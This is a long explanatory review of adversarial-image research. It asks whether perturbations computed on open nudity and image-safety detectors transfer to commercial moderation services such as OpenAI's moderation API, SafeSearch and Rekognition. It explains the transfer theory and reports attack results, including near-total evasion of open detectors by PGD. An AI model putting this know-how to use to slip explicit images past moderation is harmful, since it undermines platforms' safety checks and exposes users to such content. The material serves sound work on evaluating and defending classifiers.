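# Do adversarial images made against open NSFW detectors also fool commercial image moderation?

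## Open detectors, closed checkers and what transfer means

Image moderation means deciding which images a service will show. Large services make most of these decisions with image-safety classifiers, which are models that take an image and return a verdict, a label or a score for content such as nudity, violence or self-harm. Some of these classifiers are open detectors, so anyone can download their weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Others are closed checkers. Outsiders can send them an image through a service and read the result, but they cannot inspect the model.

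Researchers have known for more than a decade that a small, carefully computed change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it while a person notices little or nothing. Anyone with an open detector's weights can compute such a change for it. The change transfers if the altered image also gets past a closed checker that it wasn't computed for. If such changes usually transfer, keeping a checker's weights secret protects it very little. If they rarely do, the many published attacks on open detectors are poor evidence about commercial moderation.

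### Where a checker sits

Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image model that Stability AI released publicly in August 2022, has the simplest arrangement. A safety checker examines each finished image, and the user receives either the image or a black rectangle. Developers who build on a commercial model can get a similar check from a moderation API, a closed checker that a company sells or offers as a separate service. In its current guide, OpenAI explains that the generating model runs as normal and that developers should look at the moderation result before showing the output to anyone. OpenAI advises against using the scores to block output automatically, and suggests using them for logging, routing and human review.

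An upload platform runs its checker on image files from users, not on the output of its own generator. Google Cloud has presented SafeSearch, the explicit-content feature of its Vision API, as a replacement for reviewing every uploaded image by hand. The API returns likelihoods, and the platform uses them to pick images for a closer look. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a response format for its Rekognition service that includes a field for the outcome of a human review. So an image that passes the API may not have passed moderation, and a test of the API alone may measure only one of several stages.

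The two settings also differ in who controls the pixels. An uploader controls all of them, while someone using a generator through a website types a prompt, and the service checks the finished picture before the user can alter it. Pixel changes are therefore a direct threat to upload screening, but they threaten a generation service mainly when it accepts pictures from users, for example for editing. There are few direct tests of the checkers inside commercial generators.

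### How the open detectors decide

Most open detectors start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embedding of a picture closer to that of its caption. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A picture of a dog should therefore have a higher similarity to the text "a dog" than to the text "a lorry".

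Stability AI released the Stable Diffusion safety checker with almost no documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how it operates from its code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The checker computes the CLIP embedding e of the finished image and compares it with 17 stored embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇, each of which represents a forbidden concept and has its own threshold tᵢ. If cos(e, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any of the 17, the checker flags the image as unsafe. Three more stored embeddings represent "special care" concepts, and if the image is close to any of them, the checker lowers the thresholds for the other 17.

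The developers published the embeddings without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through CLIP and looking for matches. They matched 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concern sex or nudity, and none covers violence or gore. The three special-care concepts stand for depictions of children. The checker also raises odd false alarms. It blocked 8 of 15 generated pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden or "a man".

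Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, designed Q16 to help the makers of image datasets document their data, not to filter images on a live service. It is named after the sixteenth question on a published list, which asks whether the data might offend, threaten or upset people. Q16 keeps CLIP frozen and adds two text embeddings, or "prompts", one for inappropriate images and one for the rest. The prompts start as ordinary sentences, but training adjusts their embeddings directly to separate the examples as well as possible, so they no longer correspond to readable text. A new image gets the label of the closer prompt.

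The examples came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a psychology collection of 2,941 pictures rated by 2,716 people. Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 pictures with low moral ratings as examples of inappropriate images and the 712 with high ratings as counterexamples. In cross-validation, the best version used the CLIP encoder ViT-B/16 and was right 96.3% of the time. About 60 training images were enough to pass 90%. The public code defaults to the larger ViT-L/14, so two papers that report "Q16" may have run different encoders.

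LAION, a non-profit that has released several very large image datasets, built a classifier on top of CLIP to find sexual images in its own data. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, a documentation page for a data-cleaning tool that uses the LAION detector, describes it as a small neural network that takes ViT-L/14 embeddings and outputs a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Based on the layer sizes in NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, the classifier has roughly 214,000 learned parameters, far fewer than the CLIP encoder.

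The name NudeNet covers more than one model, and none of them uses CLIP. The older binary classifier labels a whole image as explicit or not. Its developer trained its backbone, a convolutional network called Xception, from scratch on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images. PyPI's *NudeNet* page describes the current package as a body-region detector trained with YOLOv8, a family of models for locating objects. The detector returns boxes, each with a score and one of 18 labels, which include covered body parts, bare feet and faces. piwheels' *nudenet* page dates the last 2.0 release to February 2021, the first full 3.0 release to September 2023 and version 3.4.2 to July 2024.

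The newer NudeNet returns a list of boxes, so users have to choose their own rules for turning those boxes into a verdict, and the rules differ considerably. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) used version 2 with four labels on one benchmark and version 3.4 with six labels on three others, to match the papers used for comparison. *SHIFT* (2026) counted any of nine exposed regions, including feet, armpits and belly, at a cut-off of 0.6. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) set the cut-off at 0.8 because NudeNet raised too many false alarms below that. A claim that an image evaded NudeNet is therefore incomplete without the version, labels and cut-off.

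*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest side-by-side comparison. The researchers hand-labelled its roughly 10,000 images in 11 unsafe categories from an OpenAI content policy. It includes a fifth detector, MultiHeaded, which puts five separate linear classifiers on CLIP. The last column below gives the F1 score on the sexual category, which combines missed images and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

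| Detector | Built on | How it reaches a verdict | Categories covered, of 11 | F1, sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | CLIP | similarity to 17 stored concepts | 1 (sexual) | 0.785 |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | five linear classifiers | 5 (sexual, violence, shocking, hate, political) | 0.757 |
| LAION's detector | CLIP | small network on the embedding | 2 (sexual, harassment) | 0.738 |
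| NudeNet, older classifier | Xception | one label for the whole image | 1 (sexual) | 0.624 |
| Q16 | CLIP | closer of two learned prompts | 9 (all but sexual and spam) | none |

The gap in the Q16 row matters more for transfer than any of the scores. Q16 has the widest coverage of the five, and many studies use it as a general "unsafe image" detector, but its training pictures contain almost no explicit nudity. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), an early attempt to make Stable Diffusion's output less harmful, reported that Q16 does poorly on such images and so added NudeNet.

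Q16 detects some nudity. Qu and colleagues assigned the categories by reading documentation and training data, not by testing, and when Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 over the ImageNet dataset, it flagged some pictures with exposed genitals. But the classes with the most flagged images were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, which is roughly what one would expect from a model of moral disapproval and very different from what a nudity policy covers. If a perturbed nude photograph gets past Q16, the original might have passed too, so Q16 is a poor stand-in for a commercial nudity checker. The Stable Diffusion checker and NudeNet are equally poor stand-ins for a violence checker.

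Researchers usually deal with this by running two detectors and calling an image unsafe if either one flags it. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines Q16 and NudeNet this way. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.665 for that pair over the categories it covers, and judged that the pair needed improvement.

Four of the five detectors in the table are built on CLIP. The encoder does nearly all the processing, and the detectors differ in the small step that follows it. An altered image that fools two of them may have fooled the same encoder twice, so it is much weaker evidence about a commercial checker than an image that fools two unrelated detectors.

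### What is public about the closed checkers

OpenAI has disclosed the most, though still little. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes omni-moderation as built on GPT-4o, then the company's general model for text, images and sound. Omni-moderation is therefore a vision-language model, meaning it takes images and text together. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's architecture, so it is unknown whether the image encoder resembles CLIP's.

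Omni-moderation checks images against six categories: two for violence, three for self-harm and one for sexual content. Hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors are text-only categories. An image sent alone always scores zero on them, so a hateful picture that passes has not evaded detection. OpenAI has a separate classifier for suspected child abuse material, but only approved organisations can use it.

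OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training data as public web data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. OpenAI refines this data through expert labelling and synthetic examples. The document's accuracy table covers only text, so a developer who wants to know how often the model misses an unaltered explicit photograph has to measure it.

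Google and Amazon describe what their services output but say almost nothing about the models behind them. According to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, the service rates an image in five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google Cloud says only that the ratings are "computed by computer vision methods". AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image* page calls the product "deep learning powered", a description that fits almost any image classifier in 2026. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues audited all three services in *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) and concluded that Amazon and Google disclose too little for anyone to characterise the underlying models.

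On open models, a researcher can check whether perturbations transfer better between similar designs than between different ones. Outsiders can't make this comparison for Amazon's and Google's checkers because they don't know which open models have similar designs. A high transfer rate from a CLIP-based detector to SafeSearch would be compatible with SafeSearch containing something like CLIP, but would not establish that it does.

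The services also leave part of the decision to the customer. According to AWS's *ModerationLabel* page, Rekognition returns labels with a confidence score and by default omits those below 50%. If altering an image lowers the confidence of its nudity label from 55% to 45%, the label disappears under the default and the image looks clean, but a platform with a 40% cut-off would still catch it. Alecci and colleagues had to define "unsafe" themselves for their audit. They counted any returned label for Amazon, and a rating of "likely" or higher in a relevant category for Google. Those choices are sensible, but a platform could make others, and an attack's success rate would change with them.

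Closed checkers also change over time, so a transfer rate measured on one describes only the version tested. In 2024 AWS moved Rekognition customers from version 6.1 of its moderation model to version 7, which added categories and renamed existing labels. Accounts that did nothing switched automatically from 13 May. Rekognition returns a version number with each answer, so testers can record it. OpenAI says in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, and that rules based on particular scores may need recalibrating.

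### Perturbations, budgets and transfer rates

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a model give a wrong answer. Let x be the image, y its correct label, and L a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y. The perturbation δ is the change that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible while the size of δ stays under a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. Most studies cap how far any single pixel value may move. Qu and colleagues set the cap at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is between two and three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Studies have to report the budget with every result, because a large enough budget lets an attacker fool any checker by painting over the picture.

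Finding δ efficiently requires the model's gradients, which show how the loss responds to a slight change in each pixel, and exact gradients require the weights. In a full-access test, often called white-box, the researcher computes the perturbation from the weights of the model being tested. Open detectors do very badly in such tests. Nobody outside the company can run one on a closed checker, so Qu and colleagues had to leave GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model, out of their perturbation experiments.

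The researcher must therefore work indirectly, computing the perturbation on an open model, the surrogate, and then submitting the altered image to the model of interest, the target. Several surrogates used together to compute one perturbation form an ensemble. The transfer rate is the share of perturbed images that the target wrongly passes, and its meaning depends on which images are counted in the denominator.

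Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 explicit images that both the surrogate and the target flag, then perturbs them all using the surrogate's weights. 900 of the perturbed images fool the surrogate, and 180 of those also fool the target. The transfer rate is 18% as a share of all the images (180/1,000), or 20% as a share of those that fooled the surrogate (180/900).

Here the two figures are close because the attack on the surrogate nearly always worked. Now suppose the surrogate is harder to fool, so that only 300 perturbed images get past it and 60 of those pass the target. The second figure is still 20%, but the first falls to 6%. The second measures how often a perturbation that works on one model also works on the other. The first is closer to what a moderation team wants to know, which is how much of what someone tries will get through. If a paper reports "20% transfer" without the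 denominator, readers can't tell these two situations apart.

It also matters that both models flagged the original images. Suppose the researcher had started with 1,250 images that the surrogate flags, 250 of which the target already passed. Counting those 250 as successes would give 430 out of 1,250, or 34%, and more than half of the "transfers" would be images that the target misses even when they are unaltered. With Q16 as the target and nudity as the content, this error could account for the whole result. Alecci and colleagues avoid it in their audit, which uses no surrogate, by counting only images that the service itself flagged before alteration.

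Even a correct count of successes does not show that the computed perturbation caused them. A checker's decisions are unstable near its cut-off, so some images will pass after any alteration. A noise control tests for this by applying random changes of the same size to the same images. If 150 of the 1,000 images in the first example passed the target after random noise, the computed perturbation would account for about 30 of the 180 successes. If none passed, it would account for all 180.

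## Theory: why a perturbation made for one model can fool another

Random noise seldom gets a flagged image past a checker, but a computed perturbation of the same size often does because it changes the image in a specific direction. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Most small changes to those numbers hardly affect a classifier's score, so computing a perturbation means finding one of the few directions that change the score substantially. The perturbation transfers if the direction found on the surrogate also moves the target's score far enough to get the image past it.

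### The first-order account

Let Lₜ be the target's loss and gₜ its gradient, with one entry for each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ,

Lₜ(x + δ, y) ≈ Lₜ(x, y) + δ·gₜ

The term δ·gₜ multiplies each pixel's change by the target's sensitivity to that pixel and adds up the results. Someone with the target's weights would point δ straight along gₜ. Someone without them has to follow the surrogate's gradient gₛ and hope that it points in a similar direction. If δ follows gₛ and its overall length is the whole budget ε, then

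rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · |gₜ| · cos(gₛ, gₜ)

The cosine is the same measure that CLIP uses to compare embeddings. At a cosine of 1, a perturbation made on the surrogate produces the same rise as a full-access attack on the target. At 0.4, it produces 40% of that rise. At 0, it produces no rise, and below 0 it makes the target more confident that the image is unsafe.

Whether the image passes depends on its distance from the target's decision threshold. In an invented example, ε is 0.5, |gₜ| is 2, and the loss has to rise by 0.3 for the image to pass. A perturbation made with full access to the target raises the loss by 1.0, far more than necessary. A transferred perturbation fails if the cosine is 0.2, because the loss rises by only 0.2, but succeeds if the cosine is 0.4, because the loss rises by 0.4.

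A borderline image that needed a rise of only 0.15 would also have passed with a rise of 0.2. The transfer rate therefore depends on the test images as well as the two models, and borderline images will produce a higher rate than blatant ones.

A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical size of the cosine between random directions in H dimensions as about √(2/(πH)). The paper applies this formula to models' internal representations, but the geometry is the same for pixels. With 150,528 pixel values, the typical size is about 0.002, and the cosine is as likely to be negative as positive. Random noise in the invented case would therefore shift the loss by about 0.002, which is why a noise control normally identifies only images that were already on the threshold.

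Attacks usually cap the change to each pixel value. The best perturbation then changes every value by the full cap, up or down according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss rises to the extent that these signs are also right for the pixel values that matter most to the target. Changes too small to see can be enough because they add up across the image. Shifting 150,528 pixel values by 0.01 each produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 3.9.

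### How well alignment explains transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived this formula in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) and tested it on handwritten eights and nines and on Android apps, some of them malware. They trained surrogates and targets on separate samples, using model types from linear classifiers to small neural networks. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had a higher ratio of transfer error to full-access error, as the cosine is supposed to predict. Within one model type, versions with smaller gradients were harder to fool.

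Demontis and colleagues also found that some surrogates are unreliable whatever the target. If a model's loss changes a lot when it is retrained on a new sample of the same data, a perturbation computed on it depends partly on quirks of one training run that another model is unlikely to share.

These were two-class problems, and the digit images had only 784 pixels. The results are also correlational. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) comes closer to a causal test by training image classifiers so that their gradients aligned less with those of a reference model. Transferred attacks became less effective as alignment fell, both on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on the much larger ImageNet.

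An older result fits less well. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared five ImageNet classifiers and found that for most images the cosines between their gradients were close to zero. Yet perturbations made for one model fooled the others much more often than random noise did.

The size of the perturbations explains part of this. They typically changed pixel values by 22 or 23 of the 255 steps, roughly nine times the cap that Qu and colleagues used on open detectors. With perturbations that large, even a cosine of 0.02, ten times the chance level, may be enough to fool another model.

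The other part is that a gradient describes the slope only at a single point, not further out. When the researchers plotted the regions where each model still gave the right answer, the edges of those regions lay close together. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured such gaps for neural networks that read handwritten digits. Along the direction of an attack, the surrogate's decision boundary was on average 1.64 units from the image, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 units from the surrogate's. Training the target on perturbed images, known as adversarial training, widened that gap to 0.63. The attack moved the image by 5 units, well past both boundaries.

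*TRS* (2021) proves a formal version of this. Suppose a model's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, where a smaller β means a smoother model. The true rise in loss can then differ from the first-order estimate by up to βε²/2. In the invented example with a cosine of 0.2, a β of 2 puts the true rise between −0.05 and 0.45, so the image might still fool the second model. With a β of 0.4, the rise is at most 0.25, so the image cannot fool it.

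Poor alignment between two models' gradients guarantees little transfer only if the models are also smooth. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) still builds on the bound behind this guarantee, and gives each model its own smoothness and gradient size. However, the bound uses the highest alignment over all possible inputs, which nobody can measure for a large classifier, let alone a closed one.

Curvature in the surrogate's loss can also make a perturbation transfer less well. A perturbation refined over many small steps follows every bend in that loss, including bends that the target's loss lacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which a basic many-step attack fooled the surrogate with 99.6% of the images and a one-step attack with only 49.2%. On a second model, the one-step attack did better, with 54.6%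 against 36.5%. A near-perfect result on the open detector therefore does not show that the perturbation will transfer.

### Shared but fragile features

The best-known explanation for why two separately trained models should have aligned gradients comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function of the image that returns a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget. They argue that photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust. People don't notice these features, but a classifier trained only for accuracy will use them. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures will learn many of the same ones, so a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both.

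In their main experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that a trained model assigned it to the wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. In one version, every class had a fixed substitute, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new model got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and normal training gave 95.3%. If it had learned what dogs visibly look like, it would have called real dogs cats and scored close to zero. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, accuracy was 63.3%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify the classes.

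To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. Perturbations from the original model most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images. The correlation is in the predicted direction, but it rests on only five architectures. The researchers did not claim that fragile features are the only cause. They cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial images that do not transfer and from which a new model learns nothing.

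Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the fragile patterns are useful mainly to models trained in the same way. They extracted the patterns from a supervised model (one trained on labelled images) and tried to train other kinds of model on them. One kind used contrastive learning, which teaches an encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the supervised model trained on the fragile patterns reached 64.5% of its accuracy with the full images, while the contrastive model reached 7.4%.

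Attacks followed the same pattern. They transferred well among supervised models with three different architectures, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive model with the same architecture. If this holds generally, architecture is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer, and researchers should first check how each model was trained.

A newer explanation is that a model usually represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. This is called superposition, and it means that changing one concept disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small artificial networks from different random starting points. When the input features were statistically independent, each network arranged its concepts differently, and only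 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data made the arrangements nearly the same, and 98% of attacks transferred.

That shows superposition can produce transfer, but it doesn't show that this happens in large image models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which also tested a small image classifier, only calls superposition at least one of the causes.

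Both explanations trace transfer to regularities in the training data, so they are less opposed than the papers' titles suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already argued that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. Researchers have not settled on a single explanation. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several more, including one based on how flat the loss is around the altered image, but published results on that one conflict.

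### Detectors with and without a common encoder

None of these studies tested image-safety classifiers, so the predictions below are inferences. They are clearest for open detectors that share a CLIP encoder.

Suppose a detector computes its score as w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the embedding and w is a list of weights. A small perturbation δ moves the embedding by Jδ, where J is a table of how much each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. The detector's gradient is then Jᵀw, which is the weights mapped back through the encoder to the pixels. Stevinson and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their artificial networks. Two detectors on the same encoder have the same J and differ only in w.

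If both detectors detect nudity, their weights and gradients should point in similar directions. But the gradients can align even when the weights don't. In an invented example, an encoder's embedding has two numbers, and the first is three times as sensitive to the pixels as the second. Detector A uses the weights (1, 1) and detector B uses (1, −1), which are at right angles. Their gradients with respect to the pixels are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8 because the encoder's more sensitive direction dominates both.

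But if B's weights were (−1, 1), still at right angles to A's, the cosine would be −0.8, and a perturbation that lowered A's unsafe score would raise B's. A shared encoder therefore ensures that a perturbation affects both detectors, but it can move their scores in opposite directions.

Transfer between LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion checker should therefore be high if both run the same version of CLIP, since both target sexual content. However, to fool the checker, a perturbation would have to bring the image under all 17 of its thresholds. LAION's detector and Q16 also share an encoder by default, but Q16 was trained to predict moral disapproval, so transfer between them is harder to predict. If the versions of CLIP differ, J differs too, and the only remaining reason to expect transfer is the weaker one that models with similar training should learn similar patterns.

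The older NudeNet classifier shares no components with the CLIP detectors. It was trained on labelled images, while CLIP was trained on captioned images using contrastive learning. The results of Li and colleagues therefore suggest poor transfer in both directions, although their contrastive models compared images only with other images, so the comparison with CLIP is approximate. Some transfer above the noise control is still likely, because both kinds of detector had to learn what naked bodies look like in photographs. Later experiments measured transfer between architectures, though mostly for ordinary object recognition.

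An unusual internal design does not by itself protect a closed moderation service. Gupta and colleagues show that if two networks compute the same function through different internal representations, any change to the pixels harms both equally. Transfer depends on how the output responds to the pixels. Agreement on ordinary images does not show that two models respond alike to perturbations, since the supervised and contrastive models that Li and colleagues compared both handle normal photographs well and still resist each other's attacks. Outsiders cannot compute gₜ for SafeSearch or Rekognition, so they can use the formula to interpret a measured transfer rate but not to forecast one.

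### Resizing, compression and differing policies

The derivation assumes that the target receives the exact pixels the attacker produced, but upload platforms often shrink or recompress an image before checking it. If P is that processing, the checker's loss depends on P(x + δ), so only the part of the perturbation that survives P matters.

Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. If a perturbation raises one pixel value by 0.01 and lowers the next by 0.01, averaging the two cancels the change. If it raises both by 0.01, the average also rises by 0.01. Shrinking should therefore weaken fine, grainy perturbations more than smooth ones. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, but by rounding, so a small change may vanish or jump to the next rounding step. The first-order formula approximates such jumps poorly.

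Processing an image does not necessarily remove the threat. According to *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the part of a gradient specific to the surrogate lies mainly in the fine detail. If so, shrinking an image may mostly remove the part of the perturbation that would not have transferred anyway. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) also describes attacks designed to allow for resizing, which tend to transfer better.

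Even heavy processing protects against some attacks better than others. DiffPure, a defence that cleans each picture with an image-generating model before classification, held one attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark to a success rate of 8.7%, but another reached 41.3%. The benchmark's budget was about six times that of Qu and colleagues.

*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence that uses several image filters, measures how well an attack on one filtered version of a model should transfer to another by squaring the cosine between their gradients. Squaring removes the sign, so a cosine of −0.4 counts the same as 0.4, even though a negative cosine would make the transferred attack backfire. Comparing transfer with and without the platform's own resizing and compression would be more informative, but outsiders rarely know how the platform does either.

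The formula also assumes that both models use the same label y for the image, but moderation policies differ too much for this to hold. For example, SafeSearch might rate a swimwear photograph as "racy", while a surrogate that flags only explicit nudity already classifies it as safe. The attack then has no surrogate decision to change, and the surrogate's gradient is a poor predictor of the target's.

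Policies also change what counts as an error. Most transfer experiments on ImageNet count any of the 999 wrong labels as a success, but to evade moderation, an image has to end up on the permitted side of every category the platform blocks. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports that when attacks using a single surrogate aimed for one particular wrong label, other models returned that label for at most 4% of the images. Evading moderation is probably easier than hitting one chosen label, since most pictures are safe, but the usual ImageNet transfer rates may still overstate how often it works.

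Differing labels also make success harder to measure. The same researchers sent altered images to Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service whose labels did not match ImageNet's, so they had to judge for themselves which of its answers were wrong.

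## Tests with full access to open detectors

The older open detectors fail almost completely against perturbations computed from their own weights. Results for vision-language models are harder to interpret, because a high score can mean either that the model resists perturbations or that the researcher's method failed to find an effective one.

### The UnsafeBench experiment

Qu and colleagues made the widest comparison, attacking five detectors they had already compared for accuracy, as well as two general-purpose vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They asked the vision-language models whether each picture was safe or unsafe, then used a smaller language model, RoBERTa, to sort the written replies into verdicts.

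For each model, they drew 500 images that it had classified correctly, and repeated the draw three times. They measured robust accuracy, the share of these images that the model still classified correctly after alteration, so every model started at 100%. They reported results for web images and AI-generated images separately.

All the alterations stayed within the same cap of 0.01 per pixel value. One was random noise, which serves as a noise control. The other three used the model's gradients:

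- FGSM takes a single step, moving every pixel value by the full cap in the direction that raises the loss.
- PGD takes up to 100 smaller steps. It recalculates the gradient each time and pulls back any pixel value that has passed the cap.
- DeepFool also takes up to 100 steps, but at each one it estimates the shortest route to the point where the verdict changes.

The vision-language models needed a slightly different attack, because pushing such a model away from the reply "the image is safe" can produce a reply about something else entirely. The researchers instead pushed each model towards the opposite verdict, and counted the attack as a success when RoBERTa classified the reply as giving that verdict.

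The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. All columns except the last are for web images.

| Model | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average | Average, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 100.0 | 60.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 41.3 | 35.5 |
| MultiHeaded | 100.0 | 70.7 | 0.1 | 32.1 | 50.7 | 40.8 |
| LAION's detector | 99.9 | 60.3 | 0.1 | 42.3 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
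| NudeNet, older classifier | 100.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Q16 | 100.0 | 49.7 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 41.7 | 35.7 |
| LLaVA | 94.5 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 45.8 | 72.5 | 66.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 16.3 | 56.3 | 63.4 |

The averages run from 29% to 51% for the five conventional detectors and from 56% to 73% for the vision-language models. But random noise counts for a quarter of each average, and it changed almost none of the conventional detectors' decisions. A detector that failed every computed attack on every image would therefore still average 25%, and NudeNet is only four or five points above that. Without the noise results, the conventional detectors average between 5% and 34%.

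Even those figures overstate robustness, because someone who has the weights can try all three methods and keep whichever works. A model's robust accuracy is therefore at most the lowest number in its row. For the conventional detectors, that number comes from PGD and never exceeds 0.3% on either kind of image. The Stable Diffusion checker's 17 separate thresholds gave it no protection.

Random changes within the same cap altered at most 0.1% of the conventional detectors' decisions, while PGD altered at least 99.7%, so the effect came from PGD's choice of changes rather than from noise alone. Results were similar across the three draws, with standard deviations of four percentage points or less.

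Qu and colleagues conclude that building a detector on a large pre-trained model makes it more robust than training a small one from scratch, as NudeNet's developer did. The difference is large under FGSM, where NudeNet scores 10.5% and the CLIP-based detectors score between 49.7% and 70.7%, but it disappears under PGD. An attacker who has the weights needs more steps to fool a CLIP-based detector but still succeeds nearly every time. The comparison also includes only one detector trained from scratch, which differs from the others in architecture and training data too.

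Robust accuracy falls both when an altered explicit image passes and when an altered safe image is flagged, though these errors matter differently to a moderation team. About 60% of the dataset's images are safe, so the samples probably included many attacks on safe images. The conclusion about conventional detectors still holds, because a result near zero means that both kinds of attack worked. For LLaVA and InstructBLIP, however, the published figures do not show how many unsafe images passed.

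### Why AI-generated images were easier to attack

Six of the seven models, all but InstructBLIP, had a lower average on AI-generated images than on web images, though NudeNet's drop was less than one point. Among conventional detectors, PGD added nothing to the gap because their scores under it were already near the minimum. Most of the gap came from FGSM. Under that attack, the Stable Diffusion checker scored 60.3% on web images and 35.3% on AI-generated ones.

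The researchers looked for an explanation in the detectors' confidence, meaning the probability a detector assigns to its verdict. In the four conventional detectors they examined, confidence tended to be lower on AI-generated images. Confidence before the attack also tended to be low on the images that FGSM and the other methods flipped. Low-confidence images are closer to the decision threshold.

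LAION's detector had nearly the same typical confidence on both kinds of image. For this detector, the paper points to the loss, which rose more on AI-generated images under perturbations of the same size. In the first-order formula, that means a larger gradient.

Qu and colleagues say both effects occur because most of the detectors were trained on real photographs, and they recommend adding AI-generated images to the training data. MultiHeaded fits this explanation poorly. Its developers trained it only on AI-generated images, and it recognises sexual content better in them than in web images (an F1 score of 0.815 against 0.692), but it lost more robustness on AI-generated images than any other model, almost ten points on average.

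The subject matter of the two collections may also affect the result. Shocking images, such as gore, make up 21% of the unsafe AI-generated images but only 7% of the unsafe web images. A fairer comparison would match the two sets by category. Most of the AI-generated images came from Stable Diffusion, so the result may not hold for newer generators.

### Attacking the encoder or the whole detector

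*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker gains from having the small final classifier of LAION's detector as well as the public CLIP encoder. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, three times the cap in UnsafeBench.

The encoder-only attack altered each explicit image to move its embedding towards the embeddings of 16 harmless pictures. The detector flagged 99.6% of the explicit images before alteration and 28.2% afterwards. When the attack targeted both the encoder and the classifier, the detector flagged none.

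A company that put a secret classifier on a public encoder would be in much the same position as the checker in the encoder-only test. Keeping the classifier secret would protect it against fewer than a third of the altered images. But the attacker would have to know or guess which encoder the company used.

Croce and colleagues then tried to make the encoder itself harder to attack. They started from an ordinary CLIP encoder φ₀ and trained a copy φ to make this quantity small:

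max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖², over all perturbations δ within the budget

At each training step, they searched for the perturbation that pushed the copy's embedding furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, then adjusted the copy's weights to shrink that distance. The method needs no labels, and because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, software written for CLIP can still use them. They trained on ImageNet images and capped the perturbations at 4/255, half the cap in the later attack.

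The detector used to test the new encoder on explicit images is very simple. It compares an image with 1,000 labelled pictures, half neutral and half pornographic, and copies the label of the most similar one. The attack targeted only the encoder.

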